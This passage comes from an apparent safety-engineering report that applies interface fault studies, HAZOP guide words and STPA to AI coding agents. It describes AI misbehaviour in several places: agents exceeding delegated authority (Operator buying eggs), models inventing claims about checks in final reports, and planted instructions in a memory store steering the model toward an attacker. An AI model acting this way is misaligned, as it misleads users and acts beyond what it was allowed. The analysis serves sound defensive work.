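Chen and colleagues use a much narrower definition: their 255 bugs all depend on both the model's response and how the harness handles it. They collected 32,373 issues from the public trackers of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They removed issues that weren't bugs, bugs that could occur without calling a model, and issues with too little discussion. They read the remaining 3,037, so the 255 are 8.4% of well-discussed bug reports that involve a model. The share is similar across the four projects, ranging from 7.5% for Gemini-CLI to 11% for CrewAI. The other 2,782 include some faults at other interfaces, such as network problems.

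They classify each bug on two axes: what the model did, and what the user saw. Adding up their figures for the four projects gives this table:

| What the model did | Silent error | Crash | Error message | Retry loop | Hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 54 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 67 |
| Gave a tool unexpected values | 9 | 19 | 14 | 19 | 1 | 62 |
| Replied in a format the harness didn't expect | 19 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 49 |
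| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't manage | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Made a false claim about events or the user's system | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Returned an empty response | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Ran into the limit on context length | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 108 | 71 | 34 | 33 | 9 | 255 |

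In one CrewAI bug, the model used a tool for asking another agent a question but didn't specify which agent. The harness passed an empty value instead and ran the tool anyway. The tool failed when it tried to read the empty value as text, and the user received a raw programming error. This bug belongs in the second row, under "error message".

The same mistake by a model had different results in different harnesses. Unexpected values crashed LangChain in 11 of 12 cases, because its code often passes the error straight up. In Gemini-CLI, the most common result was a retry loop (13 of 29 cases), because that harness often returns the error to the model and lets it try again. Classifying failures on two axes, one for each side of the interface, avoids having to assign each failure to a single side.

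Deciding where to fix a failure is harder. Developers merged a change to the harness for 62 of the 255 bugs and attributed 39 to the model. For another 116, they joined the discussion but didn't settle on where to make the fix. In one case, Codex had overwritten a user's edits to a file. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying a change, and an OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and the model needed to improve.

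Chen and colleagues publish no agreement score. Two of them labelled the same 5% of the issues independently, then divided the rest between them and discussed the doubtful cases. It is often hard to tell from a user's description whether a bug depends on a particular model response, so another team might get a noticeably different number. The 108 silent errors are probably an undercount, because users can't report errors they don't notice.

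Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, cover faults of every kind. They sampled 385 from 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes in 40 projects, and sorted them into 34 types. They conclude that failures in agents often originate at component boundaries, but give no overall share. Their counts, which don't quite add up to 385, support at least three:

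- Faults in using tools, outside services and shared resources make up 62 of 370, or 17%.
- Mismatched data formats, unstable model interfaces and changes to outside services are the root causes of 155 of 361, or 43%.
- Adding "dependency drift", where an outside library changes or doesn't support the user's platform, brings the total to 234 of 361, or 65%.

Dependency drift is a mismatch between two pieces of software, so there is a case for including it. But many of these faults appear before the agent runs. CrewAI, for example, wouldn't install on Windows because it required a library that doesn't support Windows. None of the coding agent's eight interfaces would cover that fault, so 43% is the more useful figure for someone reviewing how an agent behaves.

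The paper's agreement scores cover decisions about projects, not the coding of faults. Kappa was 0.83 for deciding which projects to include and 0.86 for sorting projects by kind. Two researchers coded the faults in batches of 25 while discussing disagreements.

Shah and colleagues also showed their taxonomy to 145 developers, of whom 83.8% said it broadly reflected their experience. That is weaker support than it sounds, because people who have just read a long list may struggle to think of what is missing. Some still named failures the taxonomy lacked: poor coordination between agents (interface 6 of the coding agent), workflows stuck waiting for human approval (interface 7), and output that has the right form but is wrong (interface 3). These failures may be rare in a sample of closed issues and merged changes because they are hard to fix with a few lines of code.

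*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers a single interface. MCP is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. In the coding agent, an MCP server would sit at interface 4. The researchers gathered 3,282 bug-related issues from 279 server projects, of which only 407 (12%) concerned MCP. They sorted these 407 issues into five broad categories, and practitioners they surveyed confirmed that all five occur in practice.

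A server also has an interface with whatever lies behind it, such as a database or a website, and a fault there need not involve the protocol. This may be why 12% seems low for programs whose purpose is to connect things. The study also leaves out faults in the model and in the official software kits for building servers. The total of 3,282 is approximate because a language model separated bugs from feature requests and questions. The best of nine candidate models matched the researchers' labels on 77% of 40 test issues. The researchers' agreement with each other on those issues had a kappa of 0.75, which again does not measure agreement on the kinds of fault.

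### Failures between agents and people

Wang, Zhu and colleagues included an incident only if the failure arose in the interaction between an agent and the people using or encountering it. All 695 of their incidents are therefore interface failures.

Their screening does allow a rough estimate of the share of failures that occur at the interface with people. After they removed cases without a real agent or an actual failure, 763 candidates remained. They excluded 68 of these because the problem lay elsewhere, for instance in a company's data practices, which leaves 91%. This is the highest figure in any of these studies, largely because of how incidents become public. Journalists and users report failures that reach people, while a company that catches a bad database command in time has little reason to announce it.

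The 12 failure modes fall into three stages. "High autonomy" means the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. "Low autonomy" means the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| | Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
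| | Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| | Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the failure in time | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| | No chance to intervene in time | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
| | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
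| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| | Delegated authority spreads | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

One incident can have several failure modes, and the average is 1.6. The kappas come from 139 incidents that two researchers coded separately, and agreement on the level of autonomy was 0.95. These scores are good, but the two researchers had revised the definitions together over more than sixteen rounds.

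Systems at both levels of autonomy can go beyond the user's request, but the effects differ. At low autonomy, an Asian student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it spent about $31 of the journalist's money on a dozen.

Because all 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, Wang, Zhu and colleagues infer that the taxonomy will not need replacing as agents gain autonomy. The evidence is thin. The researchers derived the modes from the whole collection, and about 65% of the incidents were at low autonomy, which favored modes that suit low autonomy. They acknowledge this, and also that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of autonomy from that of newer products. The uneven columns are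 still informative. Users had no chance to intervene in 60 incidents, and 54 of those were at high autonomy. The researchers decline to read this as a difference in real frequency, but it fits the obvious explanation that an agent working alone can finish before anyone reacts.

This taxonomy excludes failures that occur entirely among agents, which are covered by MAST, a taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that MAST comes from records of multi-agent runs and examines how agents coordinate. Shah and colleagues object that it doesn't connect failures to the components of a system. Without that connection, nobody can use it to work out what share of faults lies at the interface between an agent and its helper.

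### Why 8.4% and 68% can both be right

The figures differ in what counts as an interface failure and in what the researchers divided by.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | A breakdown between an agent and people | Public incidents with a real agent and an actual failure | 91% |
| Perry and Evangelist | A fault that involves something outside the module | Faults in a large system | 68% |
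| Perry and Stieg | The same | Design and coding faults from the testing phases onward | 49% |
| Shah and colleagues | Mismatched data, or a changed model interface or outside service | Agent faults with a known root cause | 43% |
| Basili and Perricone | A fault that involves something outside the module | Faults in a medium-sized system | 39% |
| Taraghi and colleagues | A fault related to the protocol | Bug reports for tool servers | 12% |
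| Chen and colleagues | A bug that needs a particular model response and the harness's handling of it | Well-discussed bug reports that involve a model | 8.4% |

A single project could produce both 8.4% and 68%. Suppose an agent has 1,000 faults, and 680 of them involve something outside the module that contains the fault, such as a database, a library or another part of the harness. Suppose also that in 84 of those 680, the failure depends on how the harness handles a particular model response. Perry and Evangelist's definition would give 68%, and Chen and colleagues' definition would give 8.4%.

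Anyone who quotes one of these figures should therefore also quote its definition. For a coding agent, 8.4% is a reasonable first guess for the part of interface 3 where the harness handles the model's output. It would be a bad guess for all eight interfaces together, as would 68%, which comes from a system without a language model.

### A large share does not show that the search works

Even the lower figures suggest that a reviewer who examines each component only from the inside will miss many faults. Lutz recommended that engineers focus on the interfaces between the software and the rest of the system, because so many safety-related errors arise there. The advice is sensible, but Lutz based it on errors that testers had already found and did not test whether following it would help find more.

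The same is true of every study in the table. Programmers, testers, users or journalists noticed a problem, and researchers classified it later. The share of failures at interfaces therefore describes where the known faults were. The number of faults an analyst finds also depends on how well each method exposes them.

Suppose a system has 100 undiscovered faults, 49 of them at interfaces. Analysts who work through the interfaces might find 30% of those 49 and 10% of the rest, or about 20 faults. Analysts who start from causes might find 25% of both kinds, or 25 faults. The interface analysts would find fewer faults even though nearly half of all the faults are at interfaces.

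Perry and Stieg's data give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Interface faults took about as much effort to find as implementation faults, so ordinary testing wasn't especially bad at exposing them. Based on the published percentages, programmers thought formal interface specifications were the best way to prevent only about 11% of interface faults, and chose informal walk-throughs of the application for about 24%.

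If half of a program's code handles calls, messages and shared data, about half of its faults would occur at interfaces even if faults were scattered at random. None of these studies measures how much of the code handles interfaces, so they can't show that faults are more concentrated there than elsewhere. To test the framing fairly, researchers would need to give separate teams the same system and amount of time, have each team start from a different framing, and count the real failures each team finds.

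## Applying guide words to each interface

A diagram of interfaces shows where to look for failures but not what to look for. Chemical engineers solved the same problem for pipes on plant diagrams with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team combines each flow in turn with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Each combination suggests a deviation, a way the flow could depart from what the designers intended. The team then works out whether the deviation could happen and what it would lead to.

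### HAZOP in chemical plants

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in the mid-1960s. According to *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024), the first publication about it appeared in 1974, the year an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. An industry guide followed in 1977 and an international standard, IEC 61882, in 2001.

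A HAZOP team usually starts from the flows between components, as Pumfrey (1999) points out in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. With most other methods of safety analysis, engineers start from a component and ask how it could break. The HAZOP team has about six members, including the plant's designers, people who will install or run it, and an expert who hasn't worked closely on the project. For each pipe, they list properties such as pressure and temperature, and apply the guide words to each property. The 2001 standard has eleven guide words, and Guiochet (2016) gives their meanings in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*.

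| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing intended happens | No liquid flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | The pressure is too high |
| Less | A quantity is too low | The temperature is too low |
| As well as | Everything intended happens, plus something extra | Water gets into the oil |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result occurs | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
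| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | The pipe carries cleaning fluid |
| Early | It happens too soon by the clock | A delivery arrives while the tank is still in use |
| Late | It happens too late by the clock | Coolant arrives ten minutes late |
| Before | It happens too soon in the sequence | The heater starts before the tank is full |
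| After | It happens too late in the sequence | The stirrer starts after the reaction has begun |

The team enters its results in a worksheet. Pumfrey reproduces part of one by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, for a line that carries hydrocarbon from storage through a settling tank to a reactor. Shortened, three of its entries are:

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard to add |
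|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No flow | Storage has run out | The reactor loses its feed, and polymer forms in the heat exchanger | Low-level alarm on the settling tank |
| More | More flow | Someone opens the bypass around a control valve by mistake | The settling tank overfills | High-level alarm; a procedure for locking the bypass |
| More | More temperature | The storage tank is too hot | Pressure rises in the line and the settling tank | High-temperature warning at the storage tank |

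A failed pump would also stop the flow, and the worksheet lists the same low-level alarm as the safeguard. A safeguard on a flow can therefore protect against several causes, including some the team never thought of.

### From pipes to information flows

In software, information takes the place of liquid. Some guide words carry over easily, but "more" and "less" are awkward for a message that simply says "yes". Pumfrey wasn't sure the chemical engineers' words would work for software, so he built a new set from research on how computer systems fail. The result was Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which he developed mostly between 1994 and 1996. It treats each transmission of information as a separate service that can fail in six ways:

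- Omission: nothing arrives.
- Commission: something arrives when a working system would have sent nothing.
- Early: the message arrives too soon.
- Late: the message arrives too late.
- Coarse value failure: the value is wrong and the receiver can detect this, for instance because a number is out of range.
- Subtle value failure: the value is wrong but looks acceptable.

How the words apply depends on how the data travel. Pumfrey describes two arrangements, channels and pools. In a channel, the reader must wait for the writer, so a late message delays the reader. In a pool, the reader takes whatever the writer last left there. If the writer is late or has stopped, the reader carries on with old data and nothing looks wrong. The coding agent's memory store is a pool, so "late" there means an outdated note, the fault that started the "clean up" failure.

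Pumfrey tried an early version on two real projects. On a gun control system for a frigate, he and two engineers produced about seventy worksheet entries fairly quickly. On an aircraft system that engineers had already analysed by other methods, a team of five took two days to cover only seven flows. Most of them didn't know the design notation well, nobody present could answer many of the questions, and they kept stopping to discuss the method. Even so, they confirmed a suspected hazard that wasn't in the earlier analysis. This result is encouraging, although Pumfrey led the study of his own method.

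### Following a deviation through a part

In the version of SHARD that Pumfrey first tried, the analyst follows a deviation only as far as the next component, and considers what that component passes on when analyzing the next flow. The interface-focused failure analysis of Yiannis Papadopoulos and John McDermid makes explicit how deviations pass through a component. For each component, the analyst lists the deviations that can leave it and explains each one by deviations that enter it, malfunctions inside it, or both.

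This analysis became part of HiP-HOPS, a larger method that Sharvia and Papadopoulos describe in *Integrating Model Checking with HiP-HOPS in Model-Based Safety Analysis*. Its software combines the explanations for all the parts into fault trees and finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of conditions that are enough to cause the failure at the top of each tree.

For the "clean up" example, the explanations could be:

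- An outdated note leaves the memory store if nobody has updated it.
- A wrong command leaves the model if an outdated note arrives **or** the model misreads the request.
- Approval of a wrong command leaves the user if the command arrives **and** either the box omits the record count **or** the user doesn't read the box.
- The database deletes live records if the approval arrives **and** the agent's account has permission to delete them.

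Combining these gives four minimal cut sets. Each contains one reason for the wrong command, one reason for the approval, and the permission. Fixing the note would remove two of them, and revoking the permission would remove all four.

Each explanation can also include malfunctions inside the part, such as goal misgeneralization. For example, "the model has learned to prefer a tidy database" can be listed alongside "the model misreads the request".

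The "or" and "and" are too simple to describe a language model, though. An outdated note will lead to a wrong command on only some runs, depending partly on how the user words the request. HiP-HOPS accepts probabilities for malfunctions inside a part, but the company would have to measure them, and the probabilities could change with the next version of the model.

### Guide words for machine learning

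In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guide words to computer vision, the analysis of images by software. They followed information from light sources, through the air and off objects, into the camera and then the algorithm, which gave them seven locations with 52 parameters in total. They used the seven basic HAZOP words, from "no" to "other than", and added ten entries for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "temporal periodic", which could describe a flickering lamp.

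The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Some had several meanings and others none, and the final checklist has 947 entries. For example, "no" combined with an object's texture suggests a blank wall. Stereo vision estimates depth by matching points between two images, so it has trouble with a blank wall, which has no distinct points to match. The work took nine experts a year, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

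The researchers then used the checklist to examine three public stereo vision test datasets. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for at least one example of each in the datasets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

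Even the best dataset lacked almost three quarters of the relevant hazards. All three lacked many effects caused by several light sources, the medium the light travels through, or the camera's sensor. An algorithm could therefore do very well on all three datasets without being tested on these conditions.

The hazards that did appear were difficult for the algorithms. Zendel and colleagues ran six algorithms on the datasets, and in all 18 combinations the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the areas the experts had marked as in the whole image. However, nobody marked the images without the checklist, so the test can't show how much the guide words contributed beyond the experts' own knowledge. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), examined five datasets and listed test cases that were still missing. The checklist later grew to more than 1,000 entries, according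 to *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*.

A HAZOP of a finished camera system covers little of how developers trained the model inside it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the steps of developing the model, and the layers inside the model. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, "no" applied to the flow from camera to classifier means that no data arrives, which leads to an erratic course. One safeguard is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the development level, "wrong" applied to labelling means that data is mislabelled, which leads to a model with low accuracy.

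They add five guide words:

- "wrong", for a wrong setting or value
- "invalid", for data that may conflict with another component
- "incomplete", for a value with something missing
- "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered
- "incapable", for data that nobody can label

The development level is the best part of this method, because it brings lifecycle stages into the grid. Tracing a classifier's error back to the labels gives an analyst more to repair than stopping at "the classifier is wrong". The new guide words are less convincing. "Incomplete" overlaps with "part of", and "invalid" with "wrong". "Perturbed" describes who caused the deviation, but deliberately altered data and accidentally corrupted data can look identical on arrival. Qi and colleagues admit that choosing guide words is quite subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause. This weakens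 their proposal to link hazards across levels through shared guide words.

Larwood and colleagues replace the guide words with questions about six properties of a machine's output, which they ask at each point where the machine gives a person information. The right-hand column applies these questions to the coding agent.

| Property | Question | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response? | How often does the agent describe a command correctly? |
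| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern? | Does it understate deletions more than other changes? |
| Variability | Does the same input always get the same response? | Does one request affect 40 records today and 4,000 tomorrow? |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | Does "tidy up" delete more than "clean up"? |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle doubtful inputs and express its own confidence? | Does the user learn that a definition comes from an old note? |
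| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the intended use? | What happens with a database larger than any in testing? |

Most of these properties can't be seen in a single message. A command to delete 4,000 records may look reasonable until somebody repeats the request and gets a command to delete 40, and the eleven guide words would probably not lead an analyst to repeat it. But none of the six questions covers messages that arrive too late or not at all. Larwood and colleagues say their questions aren't exhaustive and suggest others about the person, such as whether a user misuses the output or stops using it. They report no test of how many failures the method finds.

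### The coding agent's 176 questions

The coding agent has eight interfaces with two directions each, so the eleven guide words produce 8 × 2 × 11 = 176 questions. The two tables below cover 22 of them, 11 about the agent's final report, sent from the harness to the user at interface 2, and 11 about notes sent from the memory store to the harness at interface 5.

The last column compares each deviation with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. "Yes" means that a subdomain's name leads fairly directly to the deviation. These entries are judgements, and another analyst might well change a few.

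**Harness to user: the final report**

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | On the harm list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No report arrives | The harness crashes after the deletion | The user repeats the request | Show a log of completed actions on restart | No |
| More | The report is far too long | The model lists every record | The user misses the line about live data | Put irreversible changes first | No |
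| Less | The report understates the number of deletions | The tool returns only the first 100 rows | Nothing looks unusual | Take the total from the database | Yes: false information |
| As well as | The report includes customers' details | The model copies sample rows | Private data stay in the chat history | Mask personal data | Yes: loss of privacy |
| Part of | The report omits a failed backup | A shortened history left it out | The user thinks a backup exists | Build the report from the tool log | No |
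| Reverse | The report says the deletion failed | The connection drops after the deletion succeeds | The user tries again with a broader command | Check the database before reporting | Yes: false information |
| Other than | The report describes checks that never took place | The model invents them | The user skips the real checks | Link each claim to a logged action | Yes: false information |
| Early | The report arrives during the night | The job finishes sooner than expected | Nobody reads it for hours | Alert whoever is on duty | No |
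| Late | The report arrives after the period for undoing changes | A queue delays it | The company can't restore the records | Keep deleted data until the user has seen the report | No |
| Before | The report precedes the final count | The harness treats the first message as final | Nobody sees what the count reveals | Require the count first | No |
| After | A warning follows the deletion | The harness adds warnings only at the end | The user can't act on it | Move warnings to the approval box | No |

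**Memory store to harness: notes fetched**

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | On the harm list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No note arrives | The search finds no match | The model guesses which accounts are tests | Ask the user when a term has no definition | No |
| More | Dozens of notes arrive | The search is too loose | The notes crowd out other instructions | Limit and rank the notes | No |
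| Less | Only two of five relevant notes arrive | The harness has a low limit | The model never receives a restriction | Fetch restrictions first | No |
| As well as | A note also contains planted instructions | Text from a downloaded document got into the store | The model follows an attacker | Record where each note came from; bar outside text from giving orders | Yes: attacks |
| Part of | A rule arrives without its exception | The store cuts long notes | The model applies the rule to everyone | Reject incomplete notes | No |
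| Reverse | The harness overwrites a note it should read | The model requests "save" instead of "fetch" | The agent loses a definition | Keep earlier versions | No |
| Other than | A note from another client's project arrives | Projects share one store | One client's secrets reach another | Separate the stores | Yes: loss of privacy |
| Early | A note about next month's change arrives now | Notes have no start date | The model works on the wrong server | Add start dates | No |
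| Late | The note is out of date | Demo accounts have become paying customers | The model writes a command that deletes them | Add expiry dates; check accounts against billing | No |
| Before | Notes arrive before the user finishes the request | The harness searches too soon | The notes concern the wrong subject | Search again | No |
| After | A restriction arrives after the command has gone | The search is slow | The agent has already broken the rule | Hold deletions until the search ends | No |

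The harm list would have suggested 6 of the 22 deviations. It is good for finding problems people already worry about (privacy, false statements and attacks) but poor for finding timing problems and missing messages, which seem harmless until someone traces their consequences.

The comparison favours the guide words in one respect, since someone who began with "loss of customer data" and built a careful fault tree could also reach several of the other 16 if they already had the memory store and the final report in mind. Some of the 16 may also be too unlikely to matter for a particular product.

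### Empty cells

Omissions are easier to see in the grid than in a list, which can look complete at any length. If "outdated note" were removed from a list of thirty failures, a reader would have no reason to suspect a gap. In the grid, the cell for "late" at the memory store would be empty, and a reviewer could ask what a late note would be.

This only works if the team distinguishes a cell it has considered from one it has skipped. Pumfrey describes two ways of keeping the worksheet. Teams that record by exception write down only the dangerous deviations, so an empty cell could mean "safe" or "forgotten". Teams that keep a complete record also write down why each remaining deviation is acceptable. By 1999 complete recording had largely replaced recording by exception, and it is clearly better for someone who must approve a release without having attended the meetings.

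Most combinations of guide word and interface produce no useful result, as Guiochet found with three robots: a walking aid for elderly patients and two that worked alongside people in factories. He applied guide words to the messages between person and robot and to the conditions for each task. For each project, one analyst did most of the analysis and experts then checked the results.

| Project | Combinations considered | Meaningful deviations | Deviations that led to a recommendation | Hazards found |
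|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS (factory) | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 394 | 21 |
| MIRAS (walking aid) | 993 | 297 (30%) | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI (factory) | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 86 | 28 |

The number of filled cells is a poor measure of success. The SAPHARI analyst recorded the fewest meaningful deviations but found the most hazards. Many deviations lead to the same hazard, so a long worksheet can contain much repetition. In the walking aid study, one hazard, the robot making a patient fall, came up 88 times across the tasks and messages. The study still found every hazard that an earlier workshop had found, as well as new ones such as the robot disturbing medical staff during an intervention.

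Some gaps in the analysis don't show up as empty cells in the table. Leaving the memory store out of the diagram removes 22 questions, and leaving out a guide word removes one question from every interface. Elhosary and Moselhi count missing guide words among HAZOP's weaknesses, since a team may overlook a hazard that no guide word suggests.

### Pairs of deviations

They also criticize HAZOP for concentrating on single events. The "clean up" failure needed at least two events, the outdated note and the missing record count. A team applying "late" to the memory store would probably see that the model might write a wrong command, but might accept the deviation because a user has to approve every deletion. A team working on the approval box could likewise accept its deviation by assuming that the model's commands are usually sensible. Each cell would have a decent justification, but the customer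 records would still be at risk.

Checking every pair of interfaces takes a lot of work. Eight interfaces form 28 pairs, and using only five guide words at each interface gives 5 × 5 = 25 combinations per pair, or 700 in total. If the two directions of each interface are counted separately, there are sixteen arrows, and using all eleven guide words on each raises the total to 14,520.

Two shortcuts make the work manageable. One is to look for pairs of deviations only where the team has relied on a safeguard. If the team accepted an outdated note because "the user will check", it applies the guide words to the approval box and asks whether that justification still holds under each deviation. The other is to work backwards from a hazard to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of deviations that lead to it. This shortcut starts from a harm or hazard, which is a good reason to keep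 a short list of them alongside the grid.

### Vague words, plausible falsehoods and tired teams

"Wrong value" is precise for a temperature but vague for a paragraph, which can be false, off the subject, insulting, or true but addressed to the wrong person. Pumfrey dealt with a milder form of this problem by defining "wrong value" separately for each type of data. For a yes-or-no signal from a device, it means the signal is stuck at one answer. For a number, it means the number is either out of range or within range but incorrect. For a record with several fields, it can mean that the fields contradict each other.

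Text needs the same treatment. A message can be wrong in four of the entries used earlier to describe an arrow: content, form, meaning and authority. An injected prompt can have normal content and form but the wrong authority, and "wrong value" alone might not lead an analyst to think of that. Applying all eleven words to all six entries on every arrow would produce 1,056 questions, so it is better to use only the combinations that make sense. Guiochet did this for robots, where "early" applies to a message's timing but not to its contents.

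A plausible falsehood is harder to classify. It could go under "other than", "part of" or "less", and the table for the final report lists it under all three. SHARD's "subtle value failure" is a precedent for a separate guide word, and there is good reason to restore one for language models. Of the tool failures Iannillo and colleagues counted, more were well formed but wrong than missing. Adding "plausible but false" would add only sixteen questions to the coding agent's grid.

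But whether a falsehood is plausible depends on the receiver. The outdated note that demo accounts are test accounts was plausible to the model, but records in the billing system contradicted it. The guide word is most useful when followed by asking which other part of the system has the information to expose the error. In this case it is the billing system, which suggests checking its records before relying on the note.

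People get bored, as Elhosary and Moselhi observe, and the last interface of the day is unlikely to get as much attention as the first. Pumfrey's aircraft team worked in sessions of about three hours. At that team's pace, the coding agent's sixteen arrows would take four to five days, even with SHARD's six failure types instead of eleven guide words. Guiochet's analysts were much faster. Each project took less than half a month of one person's time, which works out at roughly 100 combinations a day for the walking aid. At that rate, the coding agent's 176 questions would take two days and the 700 pairs another week.

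The faster arrangement loses some of the debate between specialists that HAZOP was supposed to provide and depends heavily on one person. Guiochet considered the three robots about equally complex, yet the share of meaningful deviations was 45% in one project and 6% in another. Different analysts did the work, which probably explains at least some of the difference. A sensible compromise is for one person to fill in the grid and for people who know each interface to challenge it, starting with the arrows that carry irreversible actions.

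Teams can also drop guide words that rarely produce meaningful deviations. In the PHRIENDS project, "no" led to a meaningful deviation for 75 of 91 messages, while "more than", meaning that a message arrives too often, did so for only 7. But rare deviations aren't necessarily minor. For example, if an agent sends forty approval requests in a day, which is a "more than" deviation, its user may stop reading them.

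## Analysing control loops with STPA

HAZOP teams look for departures from what the designers intended, but some accidents involve no such departure. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill even though the ferries, the cars and the cars' anti-theft devices all worked as designed. A local rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The movement of the ferries triggered the device, so nobody could drive the rental cars off.

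### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson attributes such accidents to inadequate control over the whole system. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety arises from how the parts interact. A system stays safe as long as its behaviour stays within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller, such as a person, an organization or a program, enforces those limits by giving commands and adjusting them in response to feedback. In this model, component failures are only one cause of inadequate control.

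Every controller has a rule for choosing commands and a set of beliefs about the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas call these beliefs a process model. A 2012 crash in Moscow shows why these beliefs matter. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches sensing weight on its wheels didn't activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore wouldn't deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

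A component can work as designed even when the design is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because it treated sensor noise from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown. The noise was normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. Dependability theory would class that omission as a fault, so the claim that nothing failed depends partly on how failure is defined. Even so, engineers who tested the legs, the sensors and the software, each against its own specification, would have passed all three.

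STPA turns this model into a four-step procedure: listing losses and hazards, drawing a diagram of who controls what, finding unsafe commands, and explaining how each could arise.

### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

The analyst begins by asking the people with a stake in the system what they could not accept losing. Two losses and two hazards are enough for the coding agent:

| Loss | Hazard that could lead to it |
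|---|---|
| L1: The company permanently loses customer records | H1: The system deletes live records that the company still needs |
| L2: Customers lose their privacy | H2: Customer data is open to people outside the company |

An analyst could also name an earlier state as the hazard, such as the agent's poorly guarded permission to delete, but using the deletion makes the later steps easier to follow. "The approval box omits the record count" is a possible cause of H1. It would not qualify as a hazard because Leveson and Thomas keep individual components out of this step. An analyst who started with it could overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas suggest seven to ten hazards at most. Reversing each hazard gives a rule for the system, such as "the system must not delete live records that the company still needs".

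For the second step, the analyst draws each controller above whatever it controls, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The diagram shows authority and doesn't have to match the wiring. It doesn't assume obedience either, so an arrow means only that a command can be sent. The coding agent's diagram, written as a table, looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
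|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Administrator and user | Rules for using the agent; deadlines | Incident reports |
| Administrator | The agent's account | Permissions granted or withdrawn | Access logs |
| User | The agent | Requests; approvals and refusals | Approval box; final report |
| Agent (model and harness) | Tools, memory store and helper agent | Tool commands; notes to save; subtasks | Tool results; fetched notes; the helper's results |

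The model's developer is missing because the company can't direct how the developer trains the model. A developer analysing the same product would draw a different boundary.

Some mistakes in the diagram harm the analysis more than others. Leveson and Thomas let the analyst begin with one controller, one command and one controlled process, and fill in the rest later. Confusing a command with feedback usually does little damage, because the fourth step also covers feedback, but leaving out a controller is more serious. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an AI company's internal use of a coding agent. They expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. In their view this is normal for a qualitative method, which makes judgements easier to audit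 but doesn't remove them. That is a fair defence, but a release reviewer still shouldn't treat one team's STPA as proof that nothing is missing.

### Four ways to get an approval wrong

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it going for the wrong length of time. For the user's approval of a deletion, the answers could be:

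| Question | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The user doesn't approve a deletion when the data in question is a copy of customer records that anyone can read online | H2 |
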